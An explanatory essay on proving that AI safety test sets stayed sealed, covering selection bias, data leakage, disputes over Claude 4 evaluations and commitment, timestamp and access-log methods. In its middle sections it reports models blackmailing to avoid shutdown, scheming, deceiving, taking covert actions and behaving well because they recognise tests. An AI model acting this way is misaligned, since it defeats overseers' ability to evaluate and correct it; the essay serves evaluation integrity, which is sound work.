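# Proving That a Safety Test Set Was Never Consulted During Method Development

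## What it means for a test set to stay sealed

A sealed test set is a collection of questions or scenarios, kept for judging a finished method, that nobody has consulted since its authors fixed its contents. Consulting it includes reading it, training a model on it, or letting it influence the method in any other way, including through its scores. For example, a company might report that a new training method makes its model lie less, and offer as evidence a score on prompts that outsiders have never seen. The score is good evidence if the prompts played no part in building the method, but it may be very weak evidence if they did. Outsiders usually have only the company's word about whether they did.

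### Training, validation and test data

Machine-learning developers sort their data by what they allow themselves to do with it. Models learn from training data, as a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit. Validation data, which some teams call development data, is for making choices, such as which settings to use, which version to keep and when to stop training. Test data is for measuring the result. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a page of course notes, adds a fourth phase, actual use, which has no answer key and is the purpose of the other three. The notes recommend a separate validation set for anyone who might change something after a first test, and ideally only one run on the test data. Some researchers swap the terms "validation" and "test", so what people did with a file matters more than its label.

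A test score predicts a model's behaviour on new cases when the model and the test prompts are independent of each other. If someone draws prompts at random from the kind of situation that matters, and the model's builders never used those prompts, the share of failures will on average match the model's failure rate in that kind of situation, though any one score may be a little high or low. Once the prompts have helped to pick the model, a good score can come from a good model or from one that happens to suit these particular prompts, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

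*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions. The first is which candidate looked best on the sample that guided the search. The second is how well the search's result would do on average if someone ran the same search again and deployed that result on fresh cases. The answers are the same unless a search was run, and a safety claim is nearly always meant to answer the second question.

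Method development, or "search", includes everything that shapes the method: the training data, the settings, the design choices, the selection among versions and the decision to stop.

### A lab with 200 hidden prompts

A hypothetical lab's current model gives deceptive answers to 10% of prompts of some worrying kind, such as questions where honesty would embarrass the business that deployed the model. The lab announces a new training method and reports that the rate has fallen to 6% on 200 hidden prompts.

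Researchers have deliberately produced a misleading result roughly like this. On its Alignment Science Blog in May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its own misalignment tests. The measured rate of misalignment on that test fell, but automated audits that the company had held out showed no such improvement. A reader who saw only the test score would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Anthropic called this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

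### The arithmetic of choosing the best

Training on examples that closely resemble a test set is a fairly blatant way to spoil it. Choosing among versions of a method by their test scores takes much less effort and can also produce misleading results, and the size of this effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose the lab's method does nothing at all. The lab trains twenty versions with different settings, and every one has a true failure rate of 10%, the same as the old model. On 200 prompts a version will fail about 20 times, give or take. The usual size of that give or take is the standard error:

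√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points.

A version picked beforehand would score 6% or lower only about one time in thirty. But the lab runs all twenty and reports the lowest score. The lowest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the winner's expected score is 10 − (1.87 × 2.1), or about 6%. This matches the announced result, even though the method contributed nothing to it and nobody trained on a prompt or even read one. On 200 fresh prompts, the lab should expect the winning version to score about 10% again.

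*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the winner's inflation among equally good models. It is approximately δ/√N, where N is the number of test items and δ measures how much luck can raise the best score in the group. δ depends on the number of models and on how correlated their errors are. For the lab, δ is 1.87 × 0.3, or 0.56. Because the inflation shrinks only with the square root of N, the lab would need about 3,100 prompts to push it below one point.

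The same researchers estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which 173 models had scores. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%, which they estimated was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose thirteen times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. Xu and colleagues also point out that the bias comes from sampling noise, so keeping a test private does not remove it.

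The 6% figure assumes that the twenty versions' errors are independent, which is almost certainly false for a real lab. All twenty answer the same 200 prompts and probably start from the same base model. If the sample happens to contain many easy prompts, every version's score improves, so this luck doesn't help one version beat the rest. If the scores of every pair of versions have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best of twenty then shows about 7.2% at ρ = 0.5 and about 8.7% at ρ = 0.9.

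*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That works out to a correlation of roughly 0.6, at which the lab's winner would show about 7.5%. Versions of one model with slightly different settings are probably more alike than these classifiers were.

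Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the inflation more directly in *Winning by Peeking*, by auditing their own software. Their program, Orcetra, tries many small models on a table of data, and it had been scoring every candidate on the test data and reporting the best score. Using a formula that treats the errors as independent, they estimated the inflation at up to 1.30 percentage points. They then reran the searches and compared the best test score in each with the test score of the model that validation data would have chosen. The difference averaged 0.27 points. Part of the gap between 1.30 and 0.27 arises because the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but Zhang and Zhao attribute the formula's overestimate to shared noise. Peeking gained nothing on two thirds of the classification datasets, but it gained 3.25 points on the worst one.

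So correlation makes selection less harmful, often much less. But the versions still share their luck, and an easy sample can make the whole family look safer than it is. An outsider who sees only one number also can't tell how many versions were tested.

Testing twenty versions that the lab chose before seeing any score is the milder form of reuse. Adaptive reuse, in which a developer changes the method in response to its scores and tests it again on the same items, can in theory distort scores far more. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) treats this as a problem for both competitions and empirical science. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred contests on the competition site Kaggle, found little evidence of substantial harm.

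### How a test gets into a method

Choosing versions by their scores is one route among several, and some of the others leave no trace in any file.

The crudest way to unseal a test set is to train on its items. Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data, can happen by accident when a developer collects text in bulk. Files computed from test data are easier to miss. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, an account of building a program that recognises songs in live recordings, treats such files as test data. If a developer used test results to help set a confidence threshold, the threshold contains information from the test set, even when the training folder contains no test items.

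People can also carry information from the test set into the method. A researcher who has read the 200 prompts may write training examples that resemble them, without meaning to cheat. A researcher who has only heard the scores can do similar damage. Meiklejohn lists some of the ways: adding a feature after seeing which songs fail, excluding short tracks because they lowered the score, and picking the next hypothesis because a result made it look promising. An AI agent that reads the evaluation report and proposes the next version has the same effect as a person doing so. Meiklejohn is one developer describing one project, so the list doesn't show how often these things happen, but almost any team makes decisions like these.

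Using test scores to decide when to stop experimenting also counts as consulting the test set. In an example from the University of Cambridge notes, a researcher's method B scores 64% on 100 test items, against 68% for an existing method A. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps going, reaches 77% after eight experiments, and reports a massive improvement. If both methods have a true accuracy of 70%, as the example then supposes, the improvement comes entirely from stopping after a lucky score.

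Knowing a test's design can be enough to compromise it, even without seeing any of its items. If someone on the lab's training team learns only that the hidden prompts cast the model as a sales assistant with a quota to meet, they can produce several thousand sales dialogues. The model's score will then improve, but the improvement may not carry over to a medical or legal setting. Anthropic's result with similar dilemmas shows that this worry is realistic. Hiring the people who wrote the test can also compromise it, even if they share no files. If they wrote the 200 prompts and later write training data for the lab, they bring the same habits of phrasing and the same idea of what deception looks like.

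Test items can overlap with training items even if nobody looks at the test set. Meiklejohn's early data consisted of pairs of performances. No pair appeared in both training and test, but a single performance could belong to several pairs, so recording A might appear in training as part of (A, B) and in the test as part of (A, C). A program could then do well on the test partly by recognising a particular night's venue and crowd instead of the song. The lab could make the same mistake by writing 400 prompts from 50 templates and splitting the prompts at random instead of splitting the templates.

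Scientists often make this kind of error. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews from 17 fields that found leakage, which it defines as a spurious link between data and answers that inflates a model's apparent performance, in a total of 329 papers. In one study of tissue images, the training and test data contained different observations of the same patient, although the claim was about new patients.

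For language models, it is harder even to define what must be kept out of the training data, because a training document can be equivalent to a test item without sharing its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. In a separate experiment, they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half it had never seen. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scored near chance on that test. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, asks for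 a stricter separation than a random split, in which no test item is too similar to any training item.

A test that someone has consulted can still be useful for some purposes. Meiklejohn ties its status to a particular claim and to the line of versions that the results influenced. If the lab tunes its method on the 200 prompts, they are no longer a sealed test of that method or of any later version that inherits its choices, even if the lab renames the version or forgets the exact score. Another lab that has never had access to the prompts could still use them as a sealed test of its own unrelated method. A sealed test can still be a poor one, for example if its prompts catch only clumsy lies and miss careful ones.

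### The five claims

Before an outsider takes the lab's 6% at face value, the lab has to support five separate claims.

1. *The test was fixed in advance.* The prompts, the definition of a deceptive answer and the scoring rule existed in final form before there were results. Otherwise the lab could drop the prompts its model failed, or decide afterwards that a half-truth doesn't count.
2. *No one in development read it.* "No one" has to include training runs and AI agents as well as staff and contractors. Knowledge of the design and overlap with the training data belong here as well, since both bring the test's content into development by the back door.
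3. *No scores came back.* No number, ranking or remark like "better than last time" reached anyone who was still changing the method.
4. *Every run was reported.* If the lab tested twenty versions, it gives all twenty results. A reader with the full list can do the arithmetic above and recognise 6% as ordinary luck.
5. *The system tested is the system described.* The model that scored 6% is the one in the paper or the product, with the same instructions and filters around it.

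A lab can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose an outside body holds the prompts, tests twenty finished versions and sends the results only to the lab's press office, so nobody in development sees a prompt or a score. If the press office publishes the lowest figure without mentioning the other nineteen, the published result is as inflated as before.

Kapoor and Narayanan put the burden of proof on the researcher who makes the claim, which seems right for labs too. They ask researchers to argue in writing that the test data never mixed with the training data, that every input to the model is legitimate, and that the test represents the cases the claim is about. They concede that nobody can verify these arguments without the code, the data and the computing environment. In their case study of twelve papers on predicting civil war that shared complete code and data, four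 claimed that complex machine-learning models beat an older statistical method, and all four contained leakage. None of the errors was visible from the text of the papers. When a lab keeps its code and training data private, readers of its safety report are in roughly the same position as readers of those four papers before anyone checked the code and data.

Some of the five claims are harder to show than others. "Fixed by this date" concerns a single event, and one piece of evidence can settle it, such as a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) that the lab publishes on that day. "Never consulted" covers the whole of development. It requires that no employee opened a copy, no contractor described the prompts to a colleague, and no supplier of training data collected them along with other documents. One counterexample refutes the claim, but records of good behaviour cannot fully prove it,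 because they cover only the people, machines and copies that somebody thought to watch. Proving the date does not help either, since people can read a file without changing it.

An integrity check can pass without showing much about whether the test set stayed sealed. In Meiklejohn's project, one check compared a stored value with a freshly derived one, and they matched because both came from the same contaminated computation. Meiklejohn's later controls include grouping the recordings by show, freezing the candidate before a sealed run and keeping a permanent record of what each version has been exposed to. The claim is only that these controls let a later reader inspect the promise, not that they prove anyone kept it. Likewise, the lab can show that there were few opportunities to violate its claims about reading, returned scores and unreported runs, but an outsider has to judge whether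 the lab has counted every opportunity.

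## Safety tests that guide training: the dispute over current practice

AI companies run many of their safety tests while a model is in training and use the results to decide what to fix. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it means the developers have consulted the tests. In 2025, people argued publicly over whether tests used this way can still show that a model is safe. The argument concerned the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and known risks.

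### The argument over Claude 4

Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots of Claude 4 (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and used the results to guide further training. One critic thought this implied an unwritten stopping rule: keep training until a snapshot passes enough of the tests, then release it. A company that follows this rule will always release a model that passes, whatever the model is like. The model may be aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend. But it may have learned to behave well only in the situations that the tests contain, or it may recognise tests and behave well until release. It may also be a lucky draw, like the best of the hypothetical lab's twenty versions.

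The critic suggested that a company that released a deceptive model by mistake, believing it had tested enough, would publish a system card much like this one. If so, the card is little help in telling the two cases apart. For example, Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, had examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying it. Apollo never tested the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic said it expected that version to do better. It may well have been right, but it was presumably relying on its own tests, which were in dispute. The critic wanted some tests held back from the whole process and run only on the final model, as a condition of release.

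Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's alignment assessment replied. The first said that nobody had meant it as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case for Opus 4 would rest mainly on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. This reply answers the charge that Anthropic overclaimed, but it leaves open how much the tests show about alignment.

On that question, the first co-author pointed out that for most of the assessment, staff and automated systems searched for inputs that made the model misbehave, adapting the search as they went, rather than using a fixed list of prompts. A model can't memorise prompts that nobody has written yet. But the co-author conceded that the same worry then applies to the search methods, because a lab can keep training until its best ones find nothing. That seems right. A search covers more ground than 200 fixed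 prompts and stays informative for longer, but repeated training against it eventually makes it uninformative too.

The co-author also said that the team had not optimized very hard against the assessment for this release. When Claude blackmailed people in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down, the team made no targeted fix. The only fix it could reasonably have tried was training on examples just like the test, which it considered unacceptably narrow. The co-author gave a second example of a problem the team had not addressed, a tendency to take drastic initiative, but later retracted it because there had been some mitigation. The error is small, but it affects how far outsiders could rely on such accounts, since a well-placed insider, apparently writing in good faith, was wrong about whether a test result had led to a change in the model.

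The second co-author said the team kept track of how much information each test had supplied to training, and put more weight on other tests when one had supplied a lot. The team did not keep the tests and training completely separate, or deliberately ignore any test until the end, but the co-author thought it had done enough along these lines not to be concerned. Outsiders would find this more convincing if they could read a list of the tests and what each one had changed.

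The same co-author made a good point in favour of testing throughout training. A model that was hiding something would probably have slipped up at some stage, and the team had looked at many. A single test at the end gives up the chance to catch earlier slips. But the argument works only if earlier snapshots were worse at hiding, and if nobody trained away the slips as they appeared.

### Using a test as a filter

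A developer can use a test to reject models or to shape them, and much of the disagreement is about which one is happening. Suppose a lab has a long list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The lab picks an idea at random, trains a model, and runs the test only at the end. If the model fails, the lab discards it and picks another idea.

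Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 would give aligned models, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would give misaligned models, and 90 of those would pass too. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. In terms of odds:

(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 900 : 900

The lab will need five or six attempts on average, but the number of attempts doesn't change the answer, because each one is a fresh draw from the list.

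Training a model to pass the test, by contrast, adjusts the model gradually to raise its score, and the easiest adjustment for a misaligned model may be one that hides the problem from the test. If that is always possible, every model ends up passing and the chance that a model is aligned stays at 10%. Defenders of filtering conclude that a lab should keep its misalignment tests out of training and use them only to accept or reject models.

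How much a filter helps depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds after a pass are:

(1 : 99) × (2 : 1) = 2 : 99

This is a chance of about 2%. Several weak tests together could provide strong evidence, because the ratios of independent tests multiply. Seven independent tests of this quality would raise the chance to about 56%. However, tests that one team wrote in one style probably share many blind spots, so seven may provide little more evidence than one or two.

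The calculation also assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw, and real attempts often aren't. Large models are expensive, so a lab whose model fails will be tempted to adjust it and test it again. Under the first set of numbers, if the lab gives each idea up to ten tries, with small changes that affect whether the model happens to pass but not whether it is aligned, a misaligned model has a 65% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a pass implies only about a 15% chance of alignment. If the lab also studies the failures and patches them, misaligned models will pass even more often, and the test will start to become a training target.

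Starting again from scratch may not help either. Perhaps alignment is either easy, so that every idea on the list works, or hard, so that none does, and the 10% is the chance that it is easy. A lab that keeps trying until something passes will get a pass in both cases, so a pass alone is no evidence of alignment. The number of attempts does matter. A pass on the first attempt still gives a 50% chance of alignment, but a pass on the second gives 10%, because the earlier failure cancels it out, and a pass on the third gives about 1%. An outsider who hears only that the model passed doesn't know how many attempts it took, which is another reason to insist that a lab report every run.

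According to its co-authors, Anthropic's work on Claude 4 included training the model directly to refuse harmful requests, but the team mostly left the blackmail result alone.

### Training close to the test

Anthropic's result with similar dilemmas, mentioned earlier, comes from a longer set of experiments on what happens when a lab trains close to a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The models' main training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have picked it up from the internet.

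Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22% of the honeypots. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similarly structured scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that made the model reason more about its values, and removed the instructions before training. This reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

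A developer who looked only at the honeypots might have stopped there, but the held-out audits had not improved. The researchers had more success with a dataset that looked much less like the test, made up of conversations in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It matched the honeypot data's improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment.

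So two models with similar honeypot scores differed on a test that resembled neither one's training data. This is fairly direct evidence for the critic's worry that models learn the specific cases. Both the models and the broader assessment were Anthropic's own, but the company had no obvious motive to find that its simplest fix didn't generalise.

Kutasov and colleagues call the honeypots held out because they differ from the rest of Anthropic's training data, which is a weaker condition than never having been consulted. The researchers compared honeypot scores across many versions of their datasets, so the honeypots served as validation data. They describe working towards a held-out test in this way as part of what is now a standard process at Anthropic. Picking a version that scored well by chance would have far too small an effect to explain a fall from 22% to about 1%, so the main finding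 probably stands. The 1% figure is less reliable as a forecast for scenarios that nobody at the company has thought of yet.

OpenAI and Apollo Research also separated training from testing in a 2025 study of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that developers didn't intend. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as quietly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training scenarios, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is better evidence than a low rate on scenarios like the training ones. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, which accounted for some of the good behaviour. Here too, keeping the evaluations out of the training data would not stop researchers from choosing a method partly by its scores on them.

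### What companies disclose

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took deceptive actions twice in about 52,000 prompts from the same family of honeypots. The company warned that the model often identified prompts as possible tests, which made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that misbehaviour rose in some cases when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

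The card's explanation of the honeypot score does not mention training on similar scenarios. An attentive reader might have guessed it from another passage, where Anthropic wrote that the model had voiced suspicions of being tested during training too, largely in "training environments focused on higher-stakes agentic alignment issues". In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported two facts that readers of the original score needed to know. They stated outright that Sonnet 4.5 and its smaller sibling Haiku 4.5 were the only production models Anthropic had ever trained on scenarios like the honeypots. They added that Sonnet 4.5, despite a blackmail rate near zero, misbehaved in situations far from its training scenarios much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

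Outside testing of Sonnet 4.5 helps somewhat. Anthropic gave late snapshots to Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and found no significant differences between those snapshots and the released model on the behaviours they studied. Apollo saw strategic deception in 0% of cases, against up to 12% for comparison models, but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The institute saw the model act to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 did. However, the institute built its tests partly on an Anthropic tool and on the blackmail scenario. Outside tests that start from the developer's own scenarios may measure the effects of the same narrow training.

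Anthropic handled Haiku 4.5 differently and declined to publish its full honeypot results, according to a passage of the model card that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Haiku's responses had often included statements that it was being tested, and the suite was only "many similar variants of three core scenarios". Withholding the score seems more informative here than publishing another figure near zero would have been, though withholding a score is usually a bad sign.

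Google has described something closer to a sealed test. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), people outside the model development team run "assurance evaluations" that inform release decisions. Google shares high-level findings with the development team but withholds the prompts to prevent overfitting. This supports the claim that no one in development read the test, but not the claim that no results reached the team.

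The safety figures in the card, such as an 8.6-point drop in violations on text prompts compared with an older model, come from development tests, which Google ran continuously during and after training and which developers consulted. For the held-out tests, whose prompts developers didn't see, Google summarizes the results without figures, reporting only that violation rates were low and that the model was safer than Gemini 1.5. Most of this summary concerns a March version of the model, and Google repeated only the child-safety part for the May version.

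Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published six months later, mentions neither assurance evaluations nor held-out prompts. It describes specialists from outside the development team who try to provoke bad behaviour and pass on high-level findings. Readers of Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, both from 2026, have to go back to earlier cards for the approach to evaluation. These omissions don't show that Google stopped holding prompts out, but an outsider who wants to rely on the practice can no longer cite a current statement of it.

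xAI tested Grok 4.20 with the internal refusal test it had used for Grok 4. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the test as several thousand requests, in six languages, that violate xAI's policy. The test had already appeared in Grok 4's model card, so the people building Grok 4.20 could easily have known how the older model did. With thousands of prompts, choosing a version that scored well by luck matters little. Overlap between the test and the training data matters more, because xAI also trains its models on harmful queries, and a reader would want to know how the company keeps the two collections apart.

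None of these disclosures reports a test that was not consulted until development was over. The complaint about Claude 4 has also continued with a later Anthropic model. In 2026, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argued that some of the card's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. The critique does not say that the model is unsafe, only that the reassurance goes further than the evidence.

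### When the final test fails

The Claude 4 critic noticed a problem with the proposal to hold back a test until the end. If the model fails, the lab can hardly ignore the result. It will look for the cause and change something, and the test will then have guided development. A pass on the second attempt is weaker evidence that the model is safe than a pass on the first would have been. The critic suggested that labs consult some tests much less often than others, ideally only once.

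The lab could limit the damage by telling its developers only that the model failed. But developers who know only that a model sometimes deceives people have little information to help them fix it. Transcripts of the failures would help them most, but sharing those would also make the test unreliable fastest. Google's high-level findings are a compromise between helping developers and preserving the test, and how well it works depends on how much detail the findings actually contain.

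Another option is to keep several sealed tests and open a new one after each failure. The lab needs one more test than it has failures, and the tests must differ enough that fixing a failure on one doesn't also prepare the model for the next. Many variants of three scenarios would not differ enough. New scenarios can still reveal new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original blackmail research, reports four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. But somebody has to keep inventing such scenarios, and each one starts to lose its value once developers respond to it.

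A lab can also publish the failure and release the model anyway, if it thinks the danger is small enough. Anthropic more or less did this with blackmail in Claude 4. The scenarios could then have served as a fairly independent test of the next models, but Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on similar scenarios. It did not train Opus 4.5 on them, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots. That result is better evidence than Sonnet 4.5's two failures in 52,000, although Anthropic had chosen Opus 4.5's training methods partly by how well they worked on the same honeypots.

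## The case for the developer's own records: hashes, timestamps and access logs

Outsiders who wanted to know how Anthropic had used its tests on Claude 4 had to rely on staff's memories, and one well-placed person misremembered. A simple remedy is for developers to record how they use their tests at the time, in a form they can't quietly change later.

The case for relying on the developer's own records is fairly strong. They are quick to make, since hashing a file of prompts takes a fraction of a second. No outsider has to hold the test, so the prompts never leave the lab. Records also require a lab to be specific. "We held the test out" is vague enough that a lab could say it after using the prompts to compare datasets. "Two named people opened this file once, on 21 May, after we had frozen this model" is a claim that one email or one former employee could refute. An honest lab risks little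 by making the specific claim, but to sustain a false one, several people would have to keep up the same story for years.

Defenders of the developer's own records can argue that the records are useful even if they don't prove honesty, because they make lying riskier and catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than lies.

### Committing to a file without showing it

Suppose the hypothetical lab wants to prove in May that its 200 prompts already existed in March. Anything on the web may end up in someone's training data, so instead of publishing the prompts in March, the lab can publish a commitment to them in five steps.

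1. The lab puts the prompts and the scoring rule into one file, m, and settles every byte of it. An extra space would change the hash completely.
2. It generates a nonce, r, which is a long random number that it uses only once. A typical length is 256 bits.
3. It joins the two and runs them through SHA-256, a standard hash function: c = SHA-256(r ‖ m). The result has 64 characters, however long the file is.
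4. It publishes c and keeps r and m secret.
5. Later it opens the commitment by publishing r and m. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

A good commitment is *binding*, meaning the lab can't find a different file and nonce that give the same c, and *hiding*, meaning c gives outsiders no useful information about m. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are far more possible files than hashes, but finding two by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and nobody has publicly produced such a pair for SHA-256.

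The nonce keeps the committed value hidden. Suppose the lab commits to a pass mark, such as "6.0%", by hashing those characters alone. An outsider with an ordinary laptop can hash all 1,001 values from 0.0% to 100.0% almost instantly and see which one matches. Adding a 256-bit nonce makes this search infeasible, because the outsider must guess the nonce as well.

A file of 200 prompts is much harder to guess than a pass mark, but it can still need a nonce. Without one, someone with a leaked draft could hash it to confirm that it is the real test, and someone who knew everything except the answer key's last yes-or-no entry could find that entry by hashing both versions.

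### Dating a commitment and opening part of it

A hash has no date on it. If the lab first publishes c in May, it proves only that the file existed by May. To prove that the file existed in March, the lab could post c publicly that month or get a trusted timestamp. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the lab sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the pair. The authority never sees the prompts. Readers have to trust its clock and its signing key, so a cautious lab might use two authorities, or also enter the hash in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed.

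A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, but the file may be much older. To prove that a file was created after a certain date, its maker has to include something nobody could have known before then, such as a number from a public randomness beacon, which publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times.

With a single hash of the whole file, the lab must also reveal all of it or none. A Merkle tree lets the lab reveal prompts individually. The lab hashes each of the 200 prompts with its own nonce. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 100 hashes, and repeats this until one remains after eight rounds. The lab publishes that last hash, the root.

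To open prompt 37, the lab reveals the prompt, its nonce and the neighbouring hash at each level, which adds up to at most eight hashes. A reader hashes upwards and checks that the result matches the root. The other 199 prompts stay hidden. Opening prompt 37 exposes the hash of its neighbour, so each prompt needs its own nonce to stop readers from testing guesses against that hash.

The lab could answer the suspicion that its test was full of easy questions by letting an outsider pick ten of the 200 prompts at random for it to reveal. If 20 of the 200 were worthless, the ten would include at least one of them about two times in three. The revealed prompts would no longer be secret, but the lab could reuse the rest.

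### Recording who opened the file

Commitments support the claim that the lab fixed the test in advance, but the lab needs an access log to support the claim that nobody in development read it. A useful log entry records which person or program opened the file, when and why they opened it, the file's hash, and the command that ran. Clinical trials keep a similar record of each time someone breaks the code that hides which treatment each patient received.

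An ordinary log is a text file, which its owner can edit. Chaining makes edits visible. Each entry gets a hash that covers the entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

If someone deletes entry 14 of a hash-chained access log, which records that a researcher read the prompts on 3 April, the hash of every later entry stops matching. But the lab owns the log and can quickly recompute those hashes, leaving a consistent chain with no trace of the deletion. So someone outside the lab has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the lab sends it to a witness every night, the hashes in a rewritten log won't match the witness's copies. The witness receives only 32 bytes a night and learns nothing about the test. The lab can still alter entries made since the last delivery, which is a reason to send hashes often.

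None of this helps if people can open the file without going through the log. The usual solution is to encrypt the file and split the key. In the simplest version, one person holds a random string A and another holds B, which is the key combined with A so that neither string alone reveals anything about the key. Another version lets the lab recover the key even if it loses a keyholder. The key is the height at zero of a random line on a graph, and each of five people holds a different point on the line. Any two of their points determine the line, but one point leaves every key equally possible. (This last part is strictly true only because the real scheme uses modular arithmetic.)

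If each keyholder signs a log entry before handing over a share of the key, nobody can open the encrypted file alone and unrecorded. Two keyholders who both report to the head of the training team are a weak safeguard, and having one from outside the company would be much better. Anyone who splits the key or joins the shares has the whole key at that point, so the lab should encrypt the file under a new key after every opening.

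### A full record for the 200 prompts

With these tools, the lab's record might look like this.

1. *1 March.* The lab finishes the 200 prompts, publishes the Merkle root with a timestamp, encrypts the prompts and splits the key.
2. *2 March.* It registers a test plan. The plan defines a deceptive answer, names the program that will grade the answers, sets a pass mark of 7%, and says that the lab will test one version once. It also says what the lab will do if the run crashes or the model fails.
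3. *20 May.* Development stops. The lab hashes the model's weights together with the instructions and filters that it will ship, and timestamps the hash.
4. *21 May.* Two keyholders sign the log and join their shares. The test runs once, and the log records a hash of the model's answers.
5. *22 May.* The lab publishes the result, 12 failures in 200 or 6%, along with the plan and the log.

Preregistration means registering a plan before seeing results. The plan for this test shouldn't describe the scenarios, since the design alone can give a test away. The lab can publish the harmless parts and a hash of the rest.

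If the record is true and complete, the lab can't have obtained the 6% by picking the luckiest of twenty versions.

The model hash is probably the weakest of these records for the public. Someone with the weights can check it, but a customer who uses the model over the internet can't, unless hardware attestation shows what is running. A lab could also hash its training data, which would help a later investigator more than a reader today.

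### What researchers do in 2026

Several research teams now work in roughly this way, though mostly on subjects where there is little reason to cheat. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a fast model that classifies alarms in a water network as a cyberattack, a burst pipe, a faulty sensor or nothing unusual. Before generating each round of test cases, they hashed their source code, the analysis script and the question they would put to the model. The script analysed each sealed set once and would not overwrite its output. Sets from finished rounds became development data for later ones.

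Without fresh sealed sets, the team would have reported an improvement that wasn't there. One of their designs combined the model with hand-written rules. On the data the team had used to design and check it, this design beat the rules alone by 0.047 and the model alone by 0.049 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. On the fresh sealed sets, it scored 0.001 below the rules and 0.035 below the model.

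Despite the hashes, a flaw in the numbering of random seeds made 3 of the 40 cases in one of the first sealed sets identical to development cases. Mu and colleagues disclosed this, kept the results and warned that they were slightly optimistic. The simulated cases are also determined by the code and the seed numbers, so a less scrupulous team could have generated the "future" test early and looked at it. Taking the seeds from a public beacon after the freeze would rule this out. The protocol also doesn't specify who outside the team received the hashes at the time, and a hash first released with the paper can't establish the order of events.

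HydroJEV's hashes lock the method. *FLMNet* (Wang and Du, 2026), which tests models that predict whether people will click on advertisements, also locks the exact model files. Before reading any test data, Wang and Du commit to a decision rule and a list of every model file they will report, with a checksum for each. The rule includes how they will interpret a result in the wrong direction. Their software first recomputes each model's validation score and rejects any file whose score has changed. It then writes a receipt before computing the test score, and it will not run again, even after a crash. They report every model on the list.

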